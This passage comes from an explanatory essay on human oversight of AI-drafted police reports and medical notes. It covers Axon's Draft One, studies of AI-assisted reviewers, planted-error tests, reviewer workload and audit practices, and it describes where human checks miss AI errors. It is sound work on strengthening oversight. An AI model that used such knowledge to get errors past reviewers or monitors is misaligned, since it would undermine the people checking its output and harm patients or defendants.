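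The police software company Axon already offers something similar. Its product Draft One writes police reports from body camera audio, and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that officers can read the transcript and open the recording beside the draft. But unless an administrator changes the default permissions, officers in a newly created user role can generate a draft and check it against the transcript but can't watch the video to check that the transcript is accurate.

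Links make checking faster, so they should help most with errors that reviewers would look for if they had time. Measuring that benefit would take a trial that compares the share of errors reviewers catch in the same drafts with and without links.

### AI help for the reviewer

A second AI could help people review the first. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true, an AI had been deceptive or a planned action was unsafe. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer among three raters.

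People and AI scored about the same alone, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. That improvement over either alone is the potential benefit of human review, so the researchers tried two ways of helping people achieve it. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave up to three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

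| Raters' accuracy, without and with help | Three possible answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got right alone | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Questions the AI got wrong alone | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Splitting the question raised overall accuracy, but both kinds of help made raters much worse on the questions where the AI needed correcting. An employer that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that splitting the question had improved oversight.

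The interface helps explain this. When the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test about deception and 16% in a test about emotional conversations. In a test of cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were again mostly reviewing its work.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the differences may not all be due to the help. The raters were also not professionals reviewing their own cases. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. That finding supports linking a note to its transcript more than it supports adding a second model's opinion.

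Another kind of AI help, which signals how reliable each recommendation may be, has worked with doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 physicians with AI training on six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a likely range of 1.4 to 13.9.

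The traffic light may have helped because it showed physicians where to be suspicious without giving them another answer to adopt, but the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the accuracy figure. The light is also green beside any error that all three models overlook.

Using several different models as checkers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them combined caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The study didn't count false alarms, which could take up much of the time the AI reviewers were meant to save. In Shi and colleagues' data, the two language models' mistakes also overlapped more with each other than with people's. A second model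 is therefore more useful alongside a human reviewer than in place of one.

### Planted errors

Airport security uses threat-image projection to keep screeners alert for things they rarely see. An X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener marks or misses the weapon, the machine reveals that it was a test. Screeners get more practice and immediate feedback, and managers can measure the catch rate.

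Draft One has a feature that looks similar. If a police department switches it on, the software inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one in which an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". Officers can't submit the report or copy the full draft until they have removed these sentences.

The absurd errors make the feature safe but limit what it can test. An officer who notices a squirrel has looked at that sentence, but may still miss that the draft attributes a threat to the wrong person. The block on submission weakens the test further, because an officer can skim the draft, try to submit it, and look for squirrels only after the software refuses. The errors also appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, so someone who read the preview carefully has to read the text again to find them.

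Police departments haven't been enthusiastic about the inserted errors. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as admitting to "not-great feedback" on them. The digital rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

Realistic errors would be a better test. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) argues that any executive who counts human review as a safeguard should plant known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set limits beyond which the AI must defer to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that companies using AI agents measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Hospitals that use an AI checker could adopt this measure, since errors that both the checker and the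 human reviewer miss harm patients.

Suppose a hospital plants one realistic error in every 50 drafts. A doctor who reviews 40 drafts a day would see 20 planted errors in 25 working days. If the doctor catches 8, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 61%. The hospital couldn't reliably tell this doctor from a colleague who caught 12, so a ranking of individual doctors by a month's results would mostly reflect luck. If ten doctors together caught 80 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%, which is good enough to judge a department or compare two versions of the software.

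A test with planted errors shows only how well doctors catch errors of that kind. A hospital that planted wrong doses but no omissions could get a high catch rate without learning whether doctors notice missing allergies. Planting errors can also change the catch rate itself. If one draft in 100 contains a real serious error, planting two more triples the number the doctor sees. That may keep the doctor alert, which is a benefit, but the catch rate could fall again once the planting stops.

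The main danger is that a planted error is never removed. If doctors caught 40% of planted errors, they would sign notes containing 12 of the 20, and the software would have to remove each error before anyone else saw the note. Suppose a hospital plants 1,000 errors a year, doctors miss 600, and removal fails once in 200 times. Three patients a year would then have a false statement in their records that the safety measure put there. In a police report, a planted error that wasn't removed could become evidence in a trial.

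In the safest design, the planted error never takes effect. Anthropic did this when it showed testers a dangerous command that never ran. A hospital could hold a test note until the doctor signs it, then restore the original text and immediately show the doctor what they missed. It could also plant errors in copies of old notes, which removes the danger to patients, but this takes extra time and doctors would know they are being tested. Copies are the better choice for the most serious errors, such as a drug that could kill the patient.

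### Time, routing and audits

AHRQ, an American health agency, warns that automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workloads. It adds that clinicians may review AI output less carefully because they use it to save effort. A hospital can set aside time for review without waiting for the vendor, which would remove one reason for skimming.

However, in Shi and colleagues' data, spending much more time on review did not consistently make people more accurate.

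Another way to relieve reviewers is to send them fewer outputs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes more mistakes as the workload grows. Past a certain point, sending the reviewer more items let more dangerous ones through. The simulation assumes that people tire and doesn't measure whether they do, but it shows why reviewing everything can be less safe than reviewing a well-chosen part.

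Selective review depends on choosing the right drafts, however. For example, one doctor might skim all 40 drafts and catch 30% of the errors, while another carefully reads only the ten riskiest and catches 60% of the errors in those. The second doctor catches more errors overall only if those ten drafts contain more than half of all the errors.

Picking the right outputs to review is hard if the software relies on the model's own confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human help for deciding when to use the human's answer instead of the model's. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Simple rules based on known risks may be more dependable. For example, Draft One is off by default for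 felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest. A hospital could require a full review for visits with an interpreter or a long medication list. It should also check a random sample of the other notes to find out what its rules miss.

Some products are easier to oversee than others because they need less review or make more noticeable errors, and buyers who compare only accuracy will miss both differences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%, about a quarter less. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people caught some of the false matches made by commercial face recognition software, but the rate at which they accepted false matches varied nearly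 twofold across four algorithms.

Auditors can compare AI drafts with signed versions only if somebody keeps the drafts. In 2025, EFF found that Axon's Draft One discarded the draft once the officer closed the window, and quoted an Axon product manager who said this was meant to avoid "disclosure headaches" for customers. Yet to improve the product, Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) describes using a language model to remove personal details and then studying how officers changed their drafts.

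Axon has since added a setting, off by default, that lets American police departments keep the original drafts, partly because new laws require it. Another optional setting makes officers change a minimum share of the words, between 10% and 40%, before they can submit a report. Moving words around counts as a change, so officers can meet the minimum without correcting anything. Officers whose drafts are already accurate still have to alter them.

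As with AI scribes, auditors need the recording to find false sentences that officers left in. A department could check a few dozen randomly chosen reports a month against their recordings, send recurring errors to the vendor, and use the ones its officers missed as examples in the next training session.
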